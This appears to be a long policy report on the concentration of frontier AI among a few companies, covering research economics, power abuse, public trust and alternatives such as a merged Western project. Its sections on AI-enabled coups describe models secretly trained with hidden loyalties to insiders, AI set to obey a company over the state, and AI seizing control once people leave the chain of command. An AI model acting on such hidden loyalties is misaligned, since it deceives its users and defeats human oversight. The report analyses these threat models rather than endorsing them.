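Kaplan attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithmic progress, which means using better methods or data to reach the same ability with less compute. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, has been especially important. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in the first stage,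 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the $140 million training run would cost about $23 million after one year and $4 million after two. Only developers that know the new methods get these savings. Most labs shared their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT's release in 2022, but they have since become more secretive, which has made it harder for new companies to enter the market.

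Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. However, among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled each year.

Some methods also work well only at a large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ training operations, 28 times at 10¹⁷, and 91 times at the scale of its introduction in 2017. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that such methods can even make small models worse. A lab with few chips might therefore reasonably reject a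 method that would work very well at a larger scale.

Money and skill reinforce each other, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, and newcomers have to pay them extra to leave. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

AI may now be making research skill easier to buy. METR guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's current speed-up, which suggests that models already do useful research work. Strong models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are also on general sale.

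A newcomer without famous researchers could rent some of the same AI research help that leading labs use, as far as its contract allows. This would make expertise less of a barrier, but money could matter more. If AI doubles what every lab gets from its experiments, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Access to chips would then increasingly determine who can compete, unless the leaders also keep much better research models for themselves.

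### What each outcome would mean

The market could develop in several ways, with different results for customers and newcomers.

| Outcome | Prices | Quality | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers stay a few months behind | Low, except for the newest abilities | Improves quickly across many suppliers | Can start from open-weight models |
| A few companies take turns in front | High enough to pay for training | Keeps improving while customers can switch | Rare, and need very rich backers |
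| One company pulls away | As high as customers will bear | Depends on the leader's own ambitions | Can build services on the leader's model, on its terms |

More companies are not always better for the economy as a whole, because each one pays for its own training. In the earlier example, moving from one company to five raises the customers' gain, the value they get beyond what they pay, from $50 billion to $139 billion. But the total gain to customers and companies, after training costs, rises only from $140 billion to $144 billion. The total is highest with two or three companies, at about $158 billion.

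This is a reasonable economic argument for having few frontier companies, though not for having just one. It also assumes that the models are equally good however many companies there are, so it leaves out the main benefit of rivalry in AI, which is the pressure to improve them. A monopolist with no fear of being overtaken could spend less on improving its model, which would be bad for customers but might be good for safety.

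In late 2026 the lead was passing back and forth among a few companies, while followers kept prices low for older abilities. This can continue as long as M grows about as fast as F and no company's research speeds up much more than its rivals'. If one company pulled away, the gap might appear between internal models months before it showed in public rankings.

Regulators disagree with some scholars about whether to wait for clearer evidence. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that governments should set rules for the market in advance, because antitrust cases take years and give companies time to entrench themselves. Korinek and Vipra also want authorities to be proactive, but warn them against treating AI companies as a repeat of the online platforms. Weak network effects make an AI company easier for customers to leave than a social network, but automated research could make it much harder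 for rivals to catch.

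## How could a few companies, or people inside them, abuse their power?

Anyone who wants to abuse power on a large scale has always needed other people's help. A dictator needs soldiers and clerks, and a chief executive needs engineers, lawyers and accountants. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, resign or tell a journalist. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people are often unwilling to carry out the most inhumane orders. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that limit.

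The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A leader who could run operations this large with AI workers would no longer have to persuade so many people that the work was acceptable.

The risk from a dangerous ability grows with the number of people who hold it, and by the same formula, the protection against a harmful plan grows with the number of helpers it needs. Suppose a plan needs k helpers, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, and one who does so is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.99^k, which is 90% for 10 helpers, 37% for 100 and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. These figures are invented, and assuming independence is too optimistic because people who see their colleagues obey tend to obey too. Many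 terrible plans have found thousands of willing helpers. Still, a leader who needs ten helpers instead of a thousand avoids most of whatever protection the larger number provided.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published an analysis of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group, or even one person, seizes a state with AI doing the work of human supporters. They identify three risk factors:

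- Loyalty to one leader: officials replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey a particular person instead of the law.
- Hidden loyalties: people at an AI company train a model to serve them secretly while it appears to serve its users, and a government or army then deploys it.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the strongest abilities, for example in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

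AI that is loyal to one leader is mainly a danger from presidents and generals, who already command armies. AI companies are more likely to create the other two dangers. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models that it helps to build, and 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders might not notice this if the company's AI were much more sophisticated than the AI they had themselves.

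Restricted release creates exclusive access by design. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks of exclusive access to Mythos, and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Neither company abused its power by doing this. But leaving powerful AI to a few companies would make a temporary advantage permanent, which would increase one of the three risk factors even if everyone involved behaved well.

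An AI-enabled coup is still hypothetical. It would take AI that is more capable than the models of 2026, or much more deeply built into armies and governments. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies may test AI systems carefully before relying on them. But a few battalions have sometimes seized power because other forces stood aside, so plotters might not need to replace a whole army with AI.

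Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. Those who feared that the systems might turn on them would have a good reason not to try. More reckless plotters might go ahead anyway, and by removing people from the chain of command they would make it easier for the AI itself to take control.

### Could a company outmatch a state?

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, argues that the leading company could become more powerful than a government without anyone planning it. People increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and police forces, auditors and armies may come to depend on it too. As long as several companies have similar models, a customer can use one company's model to check another's. If one company pulled far ahead, its customers might have nothing strong enough to protect them from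 it.

The company could then gain power over the state in two ways. It could sell its AI to the army and police but train it to put the company's orders above theirs. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army.

The argument needs at least five assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes AI research many times faster | METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times |
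| The leader pulls far ahead before its rivals speed up too | OpenAI made a jump in hacking ability similar to Mythos's 16 days after Anthropic announced it |
| Better AI quickly becomes military power | Untested; weapons need factories, materials and trials |
| No government steps in soon enough | The US government had Anthropic's two strongest models offline within a day |
| The AI does what the company wants | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have acted in ways their makers did not intend |

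The speed of research matters most. If research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, about the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of September 2025. If it became 1.9 times as fast, the same lead would equal less than six months. The top companies have been within a few months of each other for years, so a moderate speed-up would probably leave them close enough to keep one another in check.

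If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true and all were independent, the whole argument would have about a 3% chance of being true. But the assumptions are linked, so the chance would be higher than the result of multiplying the separate probabilities, though nobody can say by how much. Very fast research would make it harder for rivals to catch up and for officials to react in time, and it might also shorten the time needed to develop weapons.

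The US government already relies on private AI to some extent. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that defence and intelligence agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, and that Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. Yet within weeks the Pentagon labelled the company a national security threat, and Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to the Miami Herald. The Pentagon would hardly have applied that label if the government could not manage without Anthropic.

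Companies are also still small compared with states. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. A company more powerful than a major state would be a danger worth preparing for, but no company was close to that in 2026.

### Abuses that need no coup

A company could abuse its power in smaller ways with the models and lawyers it already has. Some of these abuses have documented precedents.

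In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had not asked for approval. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. In May another unauthorised change made Grok repeatedly bring up "white genocide". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor for problems around the clock.

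xAI says its leaders did not know about either change to its popular chatbot, Grok, but outsiders have no independent evidence of this. Even by the company's own account, one person was able to alter what Grok told users, and someone did it again three months later. Users caught the first change because they could read Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. If someone had trained the same bias into the model, reading the prompt would not have revealed it.

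A small bias can matter when a chatbot has many users. If 100 million voters consult it and the bias changes one in 500 of their votes, that is 200,000 votes. Amodei himself warns that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users. 80,000 Hours also worries that AI advisers might favour the companies that built them because of their training, even if nobody intended it. Both dangers are still largely hypothetical, though the Grok cases make them easier to imagine.

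In the best-known dispute over the treatment of critics, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It did so in 2025, while fighting a lawsuit against Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that the groups called the demands too broad and a form of intimidation.

One of the people OpenAI subpoenaed was Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group. In an account quoted in *OpenAI #15* on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Calvin said a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. The founder of another group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and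 former OpenAI employees.

According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI replied that it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard. A company in a lawsuit may seek evidence from outsiders, so the subpoenas don't prove abuse. But private messages about a transparency bill seem to have little to do with a dispute with Musk. If OpenAI hoped to stop the bill, it failed, because California's governor signed it into law.

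This dispute involved only ordinary lawyers. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that a company with exclusive access to AI lawyers could use such tactics far more. Legal pressure now costs a company money, which limits how many critics it can pursue at once. With cheap and excellent AI lawyers, it could pursue all of them, while they would still have to pay human lawyers to respond.

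Companies could also reward their allies with early access to strong models. There seems to be no public evidence that a frontier company has done this as a political favour, but it would be hard to prove. Without published standards for choosing users, outsiders couldn't tell a favour from a security decision.

A company could also use unreleased models for lobbying. 80,000 Hours imagines a company using AI to study each member of Congress and tailor its arguments and offers to them. There seems to be no public case of this, or of a company trading on financial markets with a model that nobody else has.

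For commercial advantage, the nearest documented case is Fable's hidden limits, which held back outsiders' work on frontier AI but not Anthropic's own.

### What unchecked power does to well-meaning people

The case for a few trusted companies assumes that a company with integrity will keep it, which Cotton-Barratt (2024) gives reasons to doubt in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*. He compares a single project that builds artificial general intelligence before anyone else to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts people who meant to use it well.

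In his explanation, people can come to abuse power without starting out wicked. Most people have a mixture of generous and selfish motives. Others reward them for behaving decently and punish them for behaving badly, and because constantly faking good motives is tiring, people come to have better ones. Great power weakens this pressure, because others can no longer punish the powerful and subordinates stop telling them bad news. People who will bend rules to gain power are also more likely to get it. Once they have bent the rules, they find reasons why it was right, and doing it again becomes easier.

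If Cotton-Barratt is right, a company's past integrity is weaker evidence of how it will behave than it seems. Anthropic and its rivals built their records while customers could leave, journalists could embarrass them and governments could fine them. Giving a few companies a secure position would remove some of the pressures that made them seem trustworthy.

The evidence for this account is thin. Cotton-Barratt calls his essay deliberately one-sided and says he formed his picture partly by reasoning and partly by questioning language models about well-known theories. He also notes that someone with absolute power would at least no longer need to act unethically to gain it.

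Selection for ruthless leaders may also be weaker than he fears. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has said a few people came to lead these companies "almost by accident". If so, the most ruthless candidates did not necessarily win, although ruthlessness may still help a leader stay in charge.

A second argument in the essay applies even if power never corrupts the people who hold it. If one organisation could do whatever it liked to everyone else, they would all depend on its goodwill. Cotton-Barratt compares this to slavery, which is wrong even under a kind master. He also expects a well-meaning holder to find reasons to keep control. Because giving power away is hard to undo and keeping it leaves every option open, there will always be a case for waiting another year.

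Cotton-Barratt worries most about a single project and thinks having several would ease his concerns a good deal. They would compete to sell AI to the rest of the world, which would make everyone else stronger, and they could punish one another for bad behaviour unless they colluded. Three companies would therefore be much better than one, but relying on competition between them conflicts with the case for slowing the race.

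### What still holds a company back

In late 2026 any one company still faced serious obstacles to abusing its power. Customers could switch to a rival with a similar model. Courts could rule against the company, although most lawsuits take longer than the 18 days the Fable ban lasted.

Employees are perhaps the most direct check, because they know what the company is doing. In July, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Staff can speak out like this partly because their employers need them. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which suggests that the companies will need their staff for some time.

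Employees can check a company's leaders by walking out, but this check weakens as AI takes over more of the work. With fewer people who can walk out, a company that runs mostly on AI is easier for its chief executive to control completely and easier for an outsider to seize. Staff also do not always restrain their leaders. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees helped to bring Altman back.

### Is a government the likelier abuser?

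In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears most in this order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He argues that the companies have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or highly suspicious.

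This ranking is convenient for Amodei, who heads an AI company, and he partly acknowledges this by calling the subject awkward. The ranking is probably right about surveillance and force, since states have police and armies. It is less convincing about hidden loyalties and biased answers, because the people who train a model can introduce those without anyone else's permission. Amodei also says ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for AI companies.

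Events in 2026 give some support to his fear of democratic governments. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see the rules under which the White House reviews new AI models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the executive branch now chooses which companies may release models and which customers get them, without legislation authorising it to do so. The White House calls the framework voluntary. It had not disclosed the framework's contents or which companies were taking part, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were treated equally.

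The government may be doing more in secret. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei likened to "a secret regulatory regime", and had asked companies to pause research that could help to break encryption. The National Security Agency disputes that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei thinks the government acted wisely, but officials who can secretly block a model for a good reason can also do it to punish a company, and the public would have no way to tell which had happened.

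80,000 Hours notes that stricter government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Concentrating AI in a few companies makes this problem worse, because a president can pressure three chief executives more easily than thirty. A leader who controlled both the state and its main AI company would have an army as well as all three risk factors for a coup.

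Companies can also check governments, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But the Pentagon still had frontier AI, because it also had a contract with OpenAI. Having several companies protects the public from any one of them, but it also lets a government replace one that refuses. A company with no competitors could refuse more effectively, but it would be much harder to restrain.

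## Would concentration keep society at peace or divide it?

Control of powerful AI by a few companies could affect social peace even if nobody abuses that control. Supporters say it protects peace, because fewer people can use AI to attack power grids and hospitals, and because the state knows whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Critics say it erodes peace, because the gains go to a few owners, workers lose bargaining power, and companies make decisions for everyone without anyone's consent. Both could be right, because concentration could prevent some attacks and still make people less willing to accept society's rules.

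### How experts compare the two dangers

The claim about attackers rests on the counting argument that keeping a dangerous ability from nearly everyone makes a disaster much less likely. Whether that benefit outweighs the danger of concentrated power is partly a matter of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate both dangers, along with 22 other AI risks.

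The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

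| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, practical safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, behind the top three by a negligible margin. When all the experts chose their three most worrying risks, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts therefore considered concentrated power about as dangerous as the misuse that restricting AI to a few companies aims to prevent.

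The ranking deserves more trust than the percentages. Experts could nominate themselves, which probably attracted worried people, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The study's definition of power centralisation also includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits and covers any group with powerful AI, so the result is not specific to private companies.

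The study gives some support to the claim about responsibility. The experts assigned most of it to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues note that when many organisations share responsibility, each may leave the problem to the others. With three companies, a government at least knows whom to fine or sue. But Saeri and colleagues also warn that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, in which case governments and developers would both fail the public.

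### When the powerful no longer need workers

The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, argues that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because their work brings in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that could do almost any job would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

An invented example about schools shows how this would work. Suppose 12 years of schooling cost a government $120,000 per child and raise the child's later earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. With a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $240,000. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $5,000 a year, the government gets back only $60,000 and loses money on every pupil. Voters could still insist on good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to provide them.

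Workers would lose bargaining power in the same way. A strike hurts an employer only if nobody else can do the work, and companies pay high salaries because they need scarce skills. An employer with capable AI could ignore a strike and stop competing for staff.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments respond to people partly because they need people to function, so people could lose influence as AI gradually takes over their roles, even if no one seizes power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is reasonable because a society in serious decline might struggle to supply the chips and electricity that further progress requires.

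The labour argument is mainly about automation, and a hundred competing AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as three. Concentration affects who gets the financial gains. Competition passes much of them to customers through lower prices, while Marciniak points out that firms with market power may keep more. A government could tax three very profitable companies fairly easily, but if it came to depend on that revenue, it would have a reason not to challenge them.

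Marciniak cites research finding that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany, robots displaced manufacturing workers, but total local employment did not fall as much, partly because services grew. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment. AI may replace a much wider range of work than robots did, but these cases show that automation does not affect workers everywhere in the same way.

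People might also gain new bargaining power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate together over the use of their work in AI systems. This would help only while AI companies need new human work and cannot easily get it from outside the group.

### What happened in countries with oil

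*The Intelligence Curse* compares a future government that gets its revenue from AI to one that gets it from oil, because neither needs a productive population to tax. Carnegie Council's *The Resource Curse* makes the same point about incentives and reports that dependence on natural resources is associated with shorter lives, more poverty and more illiteracy.

Oil states differ widely, however. The Intelligence Curse itself quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can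 Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want to stay in power, so they share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis did well because their ruler had reason to fear them, even though he did not need their taxes.

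Democracy can protect people too. Masi and Ricciuti, whom The Intelligence Curse also cites, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies avoided the damage. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable, honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Countries that are already well governed when AI transforms their economies therefore have a better chance than the comparison with oil states suggests.

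The Intelligence Curse replies that AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials. With AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, a government might have nothing to fear from a revolt. The pressure that helped Omanis would then disappear, and even if people obeyed, society would not be at peace.

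Another difference is that oil usually belongs to the state, while AI companies belong to their shareholders. A government would have to tax those companies successfully before it could depend on their money. Growing dependence on such taxes would be a warning sign. In 2022, all corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

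The oil evidence supports a narrower claim than the essays make. Rulers who need neither taxes nor consent from their people often neglect them, but voters and strong institutions can prevent this, as can a credible threat of revolt.

### Do people accept companies making these decisions?

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling firm YouGov carried out for Anthropic in late 2025, only 15% did, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic, 2026). By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate this result, since it reflects badly on its own industry.

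Other surveys found more trust when they asked about using AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general to do so, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave AI companies a score of −14, which was better than the scores for large technology companies and the federal government. A negative score means distrust outweighs trust.

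Distrust of companies does not mean confidence in the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. Still, few people want companies to oversee themselves. In an August poll of 1,000 adults by Just Capital (2026), 18% chose an industry coalition to oversee AI.

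Opinion can also change quickly. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. People also use products from companies they distrust. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 77% of Americans said in December 2025 that they used AI.

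Surveys outside the United States have found similar results. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Jobs, electricity bills or the companies themselves?

AI was a campaign issue in the 2026 US midterm elections, but much of the anger had little to do with how many companies control it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Abigail Spanberger had already won Virginia's 2025 governor's race by linking high bills to data centres that should "pay their fair share". GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested that other Democrats could copy her, and New York's governor, Kathy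 Hochul, promised to make data centres pay more tax.

Worry about jobs has also grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Some of the anger is about the companies' power. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power and to replace workers. In Navigator Research's July poll of competitive congressional districts, 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite". Navigator leans Democratic and its wording was loaded, so the figure probably overstates hostility. In April, it asked a more neutral question about which industries have too much influence over politics. Respondents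 could pick up to three, and 34% included technology and AI companies, while 40% included oil and gas.

The companies' own spending gave critics something to object to. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* describes Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group with $100 million. President Trump also signed an order against state AI rules. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

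| Grievance | Evidence | Would having more AI companies help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | 71% expect fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | No, competitors would automate work too |
| Electricity costs and blackouts | Biggest concern for 29% and 24% (RealClearPolling) | Hardly, because the demand for power would remain |
| Political influence | 34% say technology and AI companies have too much (Navigator Research) | Partly, but companies can lobby together |
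| Decisions without consent | 15% trust AI companies to decide (Anthropic) | Partly, but the decisions would still be private |

Concentration only partly explains local disputes over data centres. Marciniak reports that limited electricity capacity has delayed new housing in parts of London where data centres compete for power. Ireland changed its rules for connecting data centres to the grid, and Ohio introduced tariffs that make large users bear more of the financial risk. In Chile, a court required the assessment of a data centre in Cerrillos to include climate effects. Many small companies could cause similar shortages, but a few huge customers can influence a region's grid plans and threaten to build elsewhere.

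More competition would not satisfy every critic of the companies' power. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises both an industry letter supporting open-weight models and the AI workers' statement on slowing development. He argues that the letter would spread the industry's products through society, and that the statement could let frontier companies write the rules meant to restrain them.

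There is little evidence that concentration causes unrest. The disputes described here went to voters, regulators and courts, which is how a peaceful society handles conflict. Polls about trust do not measure willingness to riot, and many people who distrust AI companies also fear for their jobs, so the cause of any unrest would be hard to identify. The evidence that concentration prevents violence is also weak, because it is mostly models and expert judgement. The polls give much better support to the claim that Americans would not readily accept rule by a few AI companies.

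### Models that another government can switch off

Concentration also affects peace between countries, because most of the leading AI companies are American. After the 18-day export controls cut off foreign customers in June, the Stimson Center warned that some countries might turn to other suppliers, most likely Chinese ones.

A single interruption can change a country's plans, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose losing access to an American model for two months would cost a country's hospitals $500 million. If its government puts the chance of this at 4% a year, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If a dispute elsewhere leads it to raise that estimate to 20%, the expected loss rises to $100 million a year. It should then be willing to pay up to that much for a model that no foreign government can withdraw, even if that model is somewhat weaker.

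Open-weight models are the cheapest way to get this security. A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing. However, it may lose access to updates, and it cannot be sure the model wasn't secretly trained to serve someone else's interests. The Stimson Center adds that open models are often cheaper than closed ones and easier to adapt to local languages and needs. It warns that the United States could lose diplomatic influence and financial ties if it does not offer good open models of its own.

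Dependence could sometimes help keep the peace, since a country whose hospitals and banks rely on American AI has a strong reason to avoid a conflict with the United States. But few governments would let a foreign power switch off systems their armies need in a war, so the richer ones have a reason to train their own. This would add competitors to the race that concentration is supposed to calm. In the Delphi study, "competitive dynamics", which covers races between states as well as companies, was among the three most severe risks.

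The idea that such a race could lead to armed conflict is still speculative. A country that loses access to an American model is much more likely to buy or build another than to fight over it. But each country that does so weakens control over dangerous abilities, which was the reason for limiting powerful AI to a few companies.

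## Would one public project or open models be better than a few companies?

A government that does not want a few private companies to control powerful AI could merge their frontier work into a single public project, or it could encourage developers to publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. Either change would take decisions away from the companies' chief executives. Whether it would make people safer depends on who could misuse the models, how hard developers would race, how easily thieves could steal the weights, who could abuse their power, and who would benefit.

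### Merging the Western developers

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two of the researchers who analysed AI-enabled coups, compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merged project would have no Western rival to race against. They expect this to help less than it seems, because teams inside the project might still compete and because a government could slow separate companies down by regulating them. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule lowered the risk far more than removing one lab did, which supports their point about regulation. A merger would also end some benefits of competition. Rivals examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

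A merged project could strengthen or weaken the West's position in the race with China. Pooling the West's chips would speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to pause for safety work at a critical point. But a merged project would be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas. China could respond by merging its own developers or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause.

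Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a single project would make model weights harder to steal. It would have fewer security systems to break into and could rely on government protection. But it would attract more determined attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. They think a merger would do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

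They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the expertise to notice and expose a hidden loyalty in the project's models. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with anyone, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can follow one project more closely than five.

A government could try to limit this power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would hold. A monopoly doesn't need to sell good models to survive, as a company with rivals does, so it would sell them only while the policy lasted.

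They think the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The answer depends heavily on how bad one considers each danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a merger lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the two are equally bad, the merger is a mistake, because the combined risk rises from 12% to 13%. If the catastrophe is more than one and a half times as bad as the dictatorship, the merger is worth it.

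Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many other people's estimates. Someone who starts from a much higher figure could accept all their reasoning and still favour a merger. Hadshar and Davidson would reconsider if only a merged project could protect its weights, or if regulation failed to slow separate companies.

Some supporters think rising training costs make a merger inevitable, and that governments should therefore start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to only one.

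They also suggest ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead. For example, it could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best one. If each year algorithms became six times as efficient and labs used four times as much compute, a tenfold gap would be about nine months of progress. Open-weight models were already no further behind than that in late 2026, so the rule would matter mainly if a leader got further ahead.

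Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. For example, a public project could be a secret laboratory that answers only to a president, or it could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly older models with many companies that adapt and sell them.

### Sharing one project among allies

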